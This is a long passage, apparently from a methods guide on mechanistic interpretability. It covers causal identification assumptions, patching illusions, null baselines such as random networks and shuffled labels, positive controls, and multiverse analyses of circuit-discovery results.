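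Lin and Liu read ten papers closely and found no section on identification assumptions in any of them, although six discussed some assumptions in passing. They also found no full falsifiability tests and only three partial ones. Their coding was perhaps too strict, since they list the IOI paper as having no such test even though it includes a completeness test, which its circuit failed.

Two coders then examined 30 more papers and again found no section on assumptions. But they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which rarely show whether a paper has such a section. They would probably have counted close to zero whatever the papers contained, so the result adds little to the first audit. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement). Lin and Liu attribute this to vague papers, but a vague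 coding rule would have the same effect.

The norm they propose doesn't depend on these counts. It asks researchers to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy, meaning the method that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
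4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

The IOI paper's abstract would describe a causal claim that rests on patching, and its main text would list the three patching assumptions, with the failed completeness test under the first. The claim would then narrow from "the mechanism" to "a set of heads that reproduces most of the behaviour". Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for real tests.

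### A patch that works through an idle route

The second patching assumption can fail when researchers patch a single direction within a component's activations instead of the whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and outputs the number it receives. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so unit 1 has no effect.

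For an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Suppose a researcher patches in activations from a run with input 5, but only along the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally. The two runs differ along this direction because unit 1 differs. The patch spreads that difference over both units, which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching unit 3, which carries the signal, would have produced the same output. The misleading direction works because it uses the variation in unit 1, which has no effect on the output, to change unit 2, which affects the output but normally stays constant.

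Makelov and colleagues then found a similar direction in GPT-2 small while looking for the signal that indicates whether the repeated name comes first or second in an indirect object identification (IOI) sentence. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it changes the model's answer as intended. DAS found a direction in the layer 8 MLP that removed 46.7% of the logit difference, although Wang and colleagues had not found that this MLP contributed significantly.

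At least three quarters of the dimensions of that MLP's activations have no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer. They could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A direction in the residual stream passed the equivalent checks, with effects of 140.7% for the full direction, 127.5% for the trimmed one and 123.6% for the whole residual stream. (Above 100%, the wrong name leads on average.)

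Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and consider such directions an ordinary feature of a network's geometry. They trimmed the direction for unit 3 of the small network in the same way and calculated an output of 1.8 instead of 5. If that is right, even the correct explanation fails the check.

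However, the 1.8 comes from leaving the trimmed direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' formula requires, gives the full 5. The trimmed version of the misleading direction also gives 5, so the check can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network. Makelov and colleagues had cautioned that the distinction is artificial there, because describing the hidden units in rotated coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions.

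The reply's objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. Patching the MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit measure can show a large effect while behaviour stays the same. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure drops by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so removing nearly half of the model's preference is a large effect for a single component.

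Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar numbers. The MLP direction flipped 4% of answers, and the residual-stream direction flipped 70%. Neither team thinks that GPT-2 normally stores the name's position in the MLP direction, but they disagree about whether a careful user of DAS would have been misled. Atticus Geiger is a co-author of both the reply and the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

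A later study, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), shares an author with the reply. It found that three common methods, including DAS, push activations outside the range the model normally produces. Whether this undermines a claim depends on what the claim is about. If later layers cancel the difference, a claim about the model's output is safe, but a claim about a layer in between may not be.

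### Attention heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

Researchers often combine several kinds of evidence to argue that an attention head has a particular role. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how much such a combination establishes. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered questions about adding and subtracting clock times. Zeroing five selected heads reduced the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, making it about 6.5 times less probable. The largest reduction for any other question type was 0.486. Task information could be read from the activations of the leading head, L0H0, and restoring that head's normal activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the ablation damage.

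A researcher could easily have reported at this point that the head encodes time addition, but Quirke tested this further by copying the head's activations from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the activations carried the operation, the model should have moved towards the answer that addition would give. The log-probability of that answer rose by 1.209, but the corresponding rise was 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The patch had therefore moved something general about the prompt, not addition in particular.

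Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five question types, and no head passed it cleanly. Some heads may still carry an operation, because there is only limited evidence that the test would detect one. A similar intervention with a known task direction raised success from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt specified a different task. In a small transformer trained for the purpose, the method overrode the prompt, but only one of three training runs produced a signal strong enough to test.

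### Which other models the claim covers

Most circuit studies examine one trained network, so a researcher who makes a claim about "language models" should explain why the finding extends to other models and specify what should carry over. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so nobody should expect head 9.6 to do the same job in a model trained from a different random initialization. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five things that might carry over: a component's function, its position, the stage of training at which it appears, its relations to other components, and its region of weight space.

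Trott tested two of these, position and timing, on heads that attend to the previous token, using four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with nine random starts for each size. In all four sizes, these heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, somewhat earlier in the larger models. Their positions varied considerably more. The results therefore support a general claim about when these heads appear in Pythia better than one about where they are. This was an easy test of generality because all the models came from one family and had the same training data. Trott also measured only what the heads attend to, not what they do with the information.

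### Rewriting an overstated sentence

Suppose a draft about Quirke's case contains the sentence "Head L0H0 encodes time addition in language models." Readers may take "encodes" to mean that the head carries the operation, which is what the transfer test failed to show. "Language models" extends a result from one model to all of them, and the sentence doesn't mention the prompts or the intervention. A version that stays within the evidence is longer:

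> In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on template questions about clock times, zeroing five attention heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875. Restoring the prompt activations of one of them, L0H0, repaired 82% of the damage. Copying its activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt favoured the addition answer no more than a control did, so we do not claim that the head carries the operation. We did not test whether other components do.

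An abstract has less room, but it can still be accurate: "Head L0H0 contributes to clock arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but we found no evidence that it carries the operation from one prompt to another."

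## Choosing the baselines and controls a result must beat

Quirke's clock-time patch would have looked like evidence that the head carries addition if there had been no control. The control supplied a null baseline, the score the same procedure gets where the claimed structure is absent. Interpretability researchers need such baselines because their methods often give convincing results on networks that have learned nothing.

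### The dead salmon

A well-known demonstration of this problem comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. In each of 8,064 voxels (small blocks of the scanned volume), they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 voxels showed a significant difference, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

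Noise alone should produce about eight significant voxels at that threshold. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like real activity. After a standard correction for the number of tests, no voxels were significant, even at a threshold of 0.25. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 26% of comparable studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not used such a correction.

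*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI interpretability needs the same statistical discipline. An explanation of a network is an estimate from limited data, so researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives, such as the same network with random weights. The paper proposes running the whole analysis on the real network and on B randomised ones, then calculating

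p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just enough for the customary 5% level.

The paper compared probes for the sentiment of film reviews in BERT, an older language model from Google, with probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can probably learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the copies did grow in the later layers, but accuracy above chance is poor evidence of learning. A correction for multiple tests removed the salmon's voxels because they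 were noise, but it wouldn't remove the probes' result, because they found a real pattern that didn't depend on training.

### What a baseline must share with the real analysis

A null baseline should lack the claimed property but match the real analysis in everything else that could affect the score, including the data, the scoring rule, the number of candidates searched and the tuning effort.

| Null baseline | What it removes | Claim it tests |
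|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | Everything the network learned | "Training produced this structure" |
| Trained word embeddings with random layers above them | What the layers learned | "The layers add something that the embeddings lack" |
| Shuffled labels | The link between the activations and the property | "The activations carry information about this property" |
| Random directions | The choice of direction | "This direction matters more than others" |
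| Random components of matched size or activity | The choice of component | "This component has a special role, not just a large effect" |
| Constant guess | All information about the individual case | "The method can tell one case from another" |

A control with random layers matters for claims that language models build a map of the world. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from activations in Pythia-160m. Probes on the embeddings, the token vectors that enter the first layer, explained about 45% of the variation. After the embeddings passed through random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and only that improvement is evidence that the layers compute anything about location.

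Two baselines can also lead to different conclusions about the same result. A team trying to extract facts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, labelled the features of an SAE by checking them against a database, and found 41 features whose labels were at least 90% precise. Only five passed the same test with shuffled labels, but 23 passed when random directions replaced the features, so the shuffled-label baseline alone would have made the result look stronger than it was. One category, "human", made up 63% of the examples and was easy to separate from the rest, so many arbitrary directions could pick it out.

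The team then corrected for this category and required each feature to beat the best of 24,576 random directions. No feature passed. Each feature had only about eight usable activations, so the team concluded that it had too little data, not that the features were meaningless.

### Saliency maps on randomised networks

The saliency-map failures that Leavitt and Morcos cited come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps at each stage. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same map throughout. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed. Two methods that multiply gradients by the input image gave mixed results. A viewer could still make out the bird, but the pattern of positive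 and negative values no longer matched the original.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced similar pictures.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a partly randomised network keeps some real structure. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the random layers above them can't either, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Many networks also have connections that carry information around a layer. In one such network, the output scores remained correlated with the originals after Binder and colleagues randomised a layer.

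This objection is weaker when every layer is random, and Guided Backpropagation failed there too. Their other objection, which applies more widely, is that maps score well for changing, so a map of pure noise gets an excellent score. Guided Backpropagation also did better than plain gradients at finding the parts of an image that mattered to the prediction, which was measured by blurring those parts. The test is therefore a reason to suspect methods that don't change with the weights, but it can't show that a method is correct.

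### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages were the ones that had activated the feature. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

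As a further control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained network fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding. The scores fell almost to chance, so the measure can detect an absence of structure. But it can't reliably distinguish structure that the network learned from structure that was already in the text.

Any given word or concept is rare in ordinary text, and random networks may preserve much of this sparse structure. Heap and colleagues used small artificial examples to show that random layers can preserve it and perhaps sharpen it. An SAE trained on a random network may therefore capture real structure that doesn't come from training. The features did differ, however. In the random copies they mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained network they responded to a wider range in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average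 score doesn't show that SAEs succeed on trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs fail on them.

To test what a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) own training contributes, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction. SAEs with restricted training scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

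The closest matches came from the mildest restriction, which kept each decoder direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point above 0.8. This left training plenty of room to change the directions, since each could turn by about 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated directions have cosines near zero, that is enough to bring a direction to a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target.

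Freezing the directions completely reduced performance more. The share of variance that one type of SAE explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score of another fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. But accuracy at recognizing a concept from a single feature hardly changed, at 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one is likely to match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs, and the results for the completely frozen versions suggest that some metrics are much worse than others.

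### Random directions and matched components

If adding a direction to the residual stream changes a model's behaviour, any push of the same size might have done so. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a steering result that failed a comparison with random directions. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B along a "harmfulness" direction had flipped 23% of its replies between compliance and refusal. In a later test with 100 requests and 20 random directions of the same length, the harmfulness direction flipped none. The random directions flipped many of the borderline replies, with a 95th-percentile rate of 61% at the lower strength and 83% at the higher one. The flipped replies were therefore not evidence that the model had responded to harmfulness in particular.

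Matching random directions to the tested direction's length is not always enough, because a network's activations vary much more along some directions than others. A covariance-matched baseline draws random directions that follow the same pattern of variation. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), erasing a proposed "cue direction" had an average effect of 0.0000 on the measure of necessity, while erasing covariance-matched random directions had an average effect of 0.0046. The random edits were about as large as the real one, so edit size doesn't explain the difference.

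Covariance-matched directions can also fail as a baseline. Reblitz-Richardson found that a single dimension accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, so nearly all of them pointed along it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 95th percentile of the baseline was 0.92, which left a real direction almost no room to score higher. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance largely solved the problem.

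Controls for an individual component have to match it on any property that could produce a large effect by itself. Removing a feature that is active on every second word will probably disturb the output more than removing a rare one, whatever either represents. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) compared 600 SAE features with controls that were active equally often, and the features scored 0.46 on its test while the controls scored 0.07. Two features can be active equally often but at different strengths, so a revised version of the test, which used three controls per feature, also matched average activation.

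### A constant guess

The team working on Qwen2.5-1.5B also tried to extract facts such as a person's native language. It learned a transformation from the person's activations to the language's activations, then picked the candidate nearest to the result from 16,648 options. A gate accepted this proposal only if a database contained two independent chains of other facts supporting it. For native languages, the gate accepted 55 proposals, all of them correct.

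The team then proposed "French" for everyone. The gate accepted 63 of these proposals, and 88.9% of them were correct. It probably accepted "French" mainly for people with other connections to France, so most of the accuracy came from the database. The gap between 88.9% and 100% is therefore a better measure of the model's contribution than the 100%.

An earlier baseline had made the extraction look more impressive. When the team skipped the transformation and took the ten candidates nearest to the person, the right language was never among them. With the transformation, the top ten included it 89.6% of the time. That baseline was too easy to beat, and a fixed list of the ten most common languages would have been much harder.

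A smaller effect remained after the team excluded very common answers. The team obtained 696 extractions from 62,000 subjects, compared with 32 when it used the wrong subject's activations and one when it used a random direction. It sampled 400 extractions but could use outside sources to determine whether they were correct for only 107, of which 90.7% were correct.

### Searching as widely as the researcher did

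Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 independent candidates, none of which has the claimed property, and each has a 1% chance of passing by luck. About ten will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Comparing the best of 1,000 candidates with one random candidate is therefore a very weak test.

The simplest remedy for selecting among many candidates is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. To keep the overall error rate at 5% with 1,000 candidates, each candidate must have a p-value of 0.00005 or lower to count as significant. If the p-values come from comparisons with B randomised networks, the smallest possible value is 1/(B + 1), so the researcher needs at least 19,999 networks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends reporting results with and without the correction, so that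 readers can see how much the selection mattered.

Repeating the whole search on each randomised network and keeping only the best score usually takes less compute than meeting a Bonferroni threshold. If the best real candidate beats the best candidate from each of 20 randomised networks, the p-value is 1/21. This also works when many candidates resemble one another, in which case Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. Researchers can also choose the candidate on one set of prompts and test it on a fresh set. That removes the advantage of a lucky choice, but the fresh test still needs a suitable baseline.

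The same team showed that too narrow a baseline search can make chance matches look like real findings. It searched about 396,000 directions for single neurons that write particular programming idioms, and compared the results with 500 random directions. None of the random directions scored, so all 13 idioms passed. But a 1-in-10,000 coincidence will probably not occur in 500 draws, whereas it should occur about 40 times in 396,000. When the team searched equally many random directions, the real neurons matched idioms at only 0.7 to 1.8 times the random rate. For 11 of the 13 idioms, at least one random direction ranked the idiom first.

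The count of candidates should include everything the researcher was prepared to report. Someone who tries every combination of five layers, four prompt templates and ten scoring rules has made 200 comparisons, even if the paper describes only one.

### Positive controls

A negative finding needs a control as well. A positive control is a case with a known effect, which the method must detect before its failure to find an effect elsewhere counts as evidence. Researchers can use a mechanism that others have established, as Goodfire did with GPT-2 small, or build a known effect into artificial data.

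Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) to recover them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE's failure to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, even when the SAE reconstructs the activations well.

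A positive control can show that a measurement doesn't work at a particular token. Reblitz-Richardson measured how strongly directions in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct overlapped with a set of directions for moral content. At the token just before the model's reply, the positive controls, which were known moral directions, scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low score for the refusal direction at that token could not show that refusal was unrelated to morality, because known moral directions scored low there too.

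A cross-prompt patching study shows how a missing positive control can mislead. To test whether the activations a model forms while reading a description of a skill are enough to give it the skill, a researcher copied activations from a run with the description into a run without it and checked whether the second run could do the task. In the first attempt, one skill seemed to transfer in 54.2% of trials, but only because the script had lined up the wrong tokens and copied activations from a worked example's answer. When the researcher copied only the activations for the final tokens that both prompts shared, the success rate was 0% at every layer.

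The researcher withdrew the 0% result, which had looked like good evidence that the skill was not stored in those activations, after the same pipeline failed on an edit that others had made successfully. The edit changes "France" to "China" so that the model names Beijing as the capital instead of Paris. It failed in all four trials, with the answer read a few tokens after the patch as in the skill experiment. "France" came before the shared tokens, so the patch left it in place and the model could still attend to it. The skill description also came before the shared tokens, so the 0% was a void result, which is not evidence for or against the claim.

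A positive control has to use the same layers, tokens and scoring as the experiment it validates, and its effect should be about as hard to detect as the one the researcher is looking for. In one positive control, the researcher patched every layer with activations from another run and read the answer immediately afterwards. The edit succeeded in all four trials, but the patch included the last layer at the last token, so it replaced the model's next-word prediction with the one from the other run. When the researcher patched only the middle layers, the edit succeeded in one of four trials.

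## Checking whether other reasonable analyses give the same answer

A result can beat its baselines and still depend on how the researcher happened to do the analysis. A different ablation, metric, threshold, set of prompts or random seed might have been just as reasonable and led to a different conclusion. Readers who see only the chosen analysis can't tell whether other reasonable ones would have given the same answer.

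In the social science study *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 73 teams tested one hypothesis on the same data, and no two got the same set of numerical results. The decisions that the organizers recorded explained less than 2.6% of the variation in results. A later reanalysis, cited in *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026), attributed most of the variation to interactions between decisions.

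A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of analytic choices and reports the spread of answers. Steegen and colleagues proposed it in 2016 for choices in data processing, according to *IPMAN* (2026). In interpretability, some choices also change which question the experiment tests.

### How a faithfulness score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any test of a circuit:

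- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them (edges)
- what value to put in
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to destroy the signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 87% for the IOI circuit by replacing components outside the circuit with their average activations, except at the token positions the circuit specifies. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median faithfulness rose well above 100%, meaning the right name's lead over the wrong one was larger in the circuit than in the full model. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues originally described the circuit in terms of edges. Scores tended to fall when Miller and colleagues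 used activations from another prompt instead of averages, and when they ignored token positions.

Even the order of averaging and dividing can change a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives a substantially higher score for their circuit too.

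Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues took the wide spread as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) consider most of the extreme scores harmless, because the score is divided by the size of the full model's effect and can become very large on prompts where that effect is small.

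The choice of ablation can also determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and the edge seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zero destroys the position information, and the edge becomes essential. Both answers are right, because working out positions counts as part of the task only under zero ablation. This is another reason to name the intervention in the claim.

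### Several circuits for one behaviour

Analyses that use the same ablation can still give different answers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on networks small enough for researchers to check every possible explanation. That work found multiple circuits that made no errors, and multiple interpretations of the same circuit. Statisticians call a problem non-identifiable when even unlimited data could not single out one explanation.

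In language models, researchers can't check every circuit, but they can see whether small changes in method lead to different ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) did this for three standard tasks. Two settings of the same discovery method found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on one of these tasks, the year-completion task that Goodfire also used. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of examples, so neither was clearly better, yet they shared only three edges. Their Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in either circuit, was 3/35, or 0.086.

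Méloux and colleagues also reran circuit discovery on 100 random resamples of each dataset (bootstrapping). The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56 across models and tasks. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if this average is above 0.8. They also note that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, because small samples and approximate methods can also cause instability.

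Paraphrasing the prompts mattered less in their experiments, with an average index of 0.80. But they didn't paraphrase the prompts for the subject–verb agreement task, in which a model chooses between verbs like "is" and "are". On that task, Wu, Tonin and Cevher found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits in GPT-2 small had almost no edges in common. A circuit based on one template may therefore describe only how the model handles that template.

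### The flip rate and the filing rule

To summarize a multiverse of circuits, Ajay Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* first converts each circuit into a short claim using a fixed program. The flip rate is the proportion of pairs of analyses that lead to different claims. If N analyses produce a claim, and n_c of them produce claim c, then

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

with the sum taken over all the claims. The modal share is the proportion of analyses that support the commonest claim. Mahale's filing rule accepts a claim at tolerance α only if the modal share is at least 1 − α. The rule is meant for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The loosest tolerance that Mahale considers is 0.20, so at least 80% of the analyses have to agree.

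Suppose ten analyses split 6, 3 and 1 across three claims. Of the 45 pairs of analyses, 15 agree within the group of six and 3 agree within the group of three, so 27 disagree. The flip rate is 27/45, or 0.60. The modal share is 6/10, also 0.60, so the claim fails. The two figures match by coincidence, since a 6–4 split has the same modal share but a flip rate of 0.53. A 9–1 split would pass, with a modal share of 0.90 and a flip rate of 0.20.

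All ten analyses can agree on a false claim if they share a flaw, so passing the rule does not show that the claim is true.

### A multiverse for the IOI circuit

Mahale applied these measures to the IOI task in GPT-2 small, varying seven choices. All the options came from published code, and Mahale fixed the grid and the decision rules before the main run. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations.

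| Choice | Options planned | Flip rate if everyone makes the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Metric used to evaluate the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective used to score edges | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold that sets circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Only 7,561 combinations produced a claim, because no circuit met the threshold in the rest. Each metric had 3,960 combinations, of which 13 failed for comprehensiveness (how much is lost when the circuit is removed) and 3,083 failed for sufficiency (how well the circuit does alone). Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the analyses that produced a claim, instead of the planned 25%.

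Each claim was about whether the circuit was mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed in size. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, that the circuit was distributed and mainly in the early layers, had a modal share of 41.1%, about half of what the loosest tolerance requires. The second most common, with 28.5%, was that the circuit was sparse and mainly in the late layers. A reader given only one of these claims would not learn about the other. Standardizing the metric reduced the flip rate more than standardizing any other choice, but only to 59.4%.

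Much of the disagreement is about size. The selected circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, so it is not surprising that their descriptions differed. Removing size from the wording reduces the flip rate to 57.3%. Also limiting the comparison to circuits with the same number of edges reduces it to 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold Mahale had set for instability.

This 27.1% averages over circuit sizes with very different flip rates. In a nearly identical calculation that keeps size in the wording (27.5%), the flip rate is 45% for circuits with 10 edges and zero for those with 5,000 or 10,000. The 10-edge circuits account for about 87% of all the disagreeing pairs. They also got only about 51% of the examples right, so many of them could not explain how the model does the task. The problem would remain without them, because the flip rate is between 34% and 58% at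 every size from 20 to 2,000 edges.

Circuit size also distorts the comparison with random circuits. When Mahale pooled all sizes, random circuits seemed more stable than discovered ones, with a flip rate of 67.7%. But a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every component, so it always leads to the same claim. With size held fixed, discovered circuits were more stable overall, with a flip rate of 27.5% compared with 42.3% for random ones. Their flip rate was lower at every size up to 200 edges but higher between 500 and 2,000. Discovery therefore finds more than noise, but not enough to determine which layers a report should name.

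The flip rate is not the probability that two real researchers would disagree, because the grid weights rarely used and popular ablations equally, and researchers who copy one another's settings would agree more often. The study covers only one model and one task. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160m, but the paper appeared before the repeat was run.

### Whether the different circuits do the same thing

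Makou and colleagues raise the best objection to counting such disagreements, which is that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using tokens rare in the training data for some circuits and common tokens for others. Average overlaps between circuits ranged from 0.37 to 0.79. Yet in the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Edges that appeared in only one condition improved performance almost as much in the other conditions as in their own.

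As a positive control, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference. But the Pythia circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer tokens scored 92.1% on common tokens, while those found with common tokens scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer tokens were also larger, which may explain the gap.

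Mahale tested the objection by recording which examples each circuit got right. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples, but their agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.015. Knowing which examples one circuit got right therefore barely helped predict which ones another would get right, so the circuits were not functionally equivalent.

This answers the objection for Mahale's pool of circuits, but many circuits in that pool barely do the task. Two circuits that are each right half the time, on different examples, are unlikely to be equivalent explanations. At the top of the range, accuracy reached 95% and agreement 92%, and kappa was low mainly because the circuits' few errors fell on different examples. Makou and colleagues first checked that each circuit in the larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Their objection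 may well hold for the better circuits in Mahale's grid, but testing it would require setting a similar minimum accuracy before comparing circuits.

Showing that two circuits are equivalent does not justify a claim about where a behaviour happens. If an early-layer circuit and a late-layer circuit reproduce the behaviour equally well, it is misleading to report that the behaviour "happens in the early layers". The researcher could instead claim whatever the two circuits have in common.

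### A version small enough to run

Most researchers can't run thousands of analyses, and *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect. Researchers should therefore give a reason for each option, such as its use in earlier work. They should also set a minimum performance level for the circuits and compare circuits of similar size.

The metric and the size threshold take the least compute to vary, because they don't require a new search. Mahale ran discovery 1,320 times and evaluated each result under 12 combinations of metric and threshold. The metric also had the largest effect on the claim, so it is a good choice to vary first.

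Next, the researcher should vary ablation and corrupted prompts together, because their interaction accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size. The table of flip rates doesn't show this interaction. Rewolinski and colleagues explain how such effects get lost, using an example with three two-way decisions. Changing either of the first two always shifts accuracy by 5 points, but whether it goes up or down depends on the other decision. These effects average to zero, so a simple regression gives both decisions an importance of zero and ranks the third, which always shifts accuracy by 4 points, above them. To avoid this, they compare analyses that differ in only one decision and average the sizes of the differences.

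The same reasoning applies to seeds. Making everyone use one seed barely changed Mahale's flip rate, but this doesn't show that the seed has no effect, because it might shift the result in different directions under different settings. Rerunning the preferred analysis on fresh samples of prompts tests this directly. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples, which is realistic with fast approximate methods. Makou and colleagues used a slower method that took about 736 GPU-hours in total, and settled for three samples per condition.

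Prompt templates had little effect in Mahale's grid, but the grid tested only two. Given what Wu, Tonin and Cevher found, a small study should use at least two templates with different sentence structures.

A reasonable small grid might combine three pairings of ablation and corrupted prompt, two templates, three metrics and two thresholds. This gives 36 analyses from only six discovery runs. If that still takes too much compute, the researcher can run a sample of the analyses. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (Liu, Althoff and Heer, 2023) found that about 20% of a multiverse was enough, on average, to estimate accurately how much each decision matters. One of its methods goes through the options in turn and picks an untried analysis that uses each one, so that no option is left out. The paper tested this on statistical analyses, not circuits, and 20% of 36 is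 only seven analyses, so sampling is mainly useful for larger grids.

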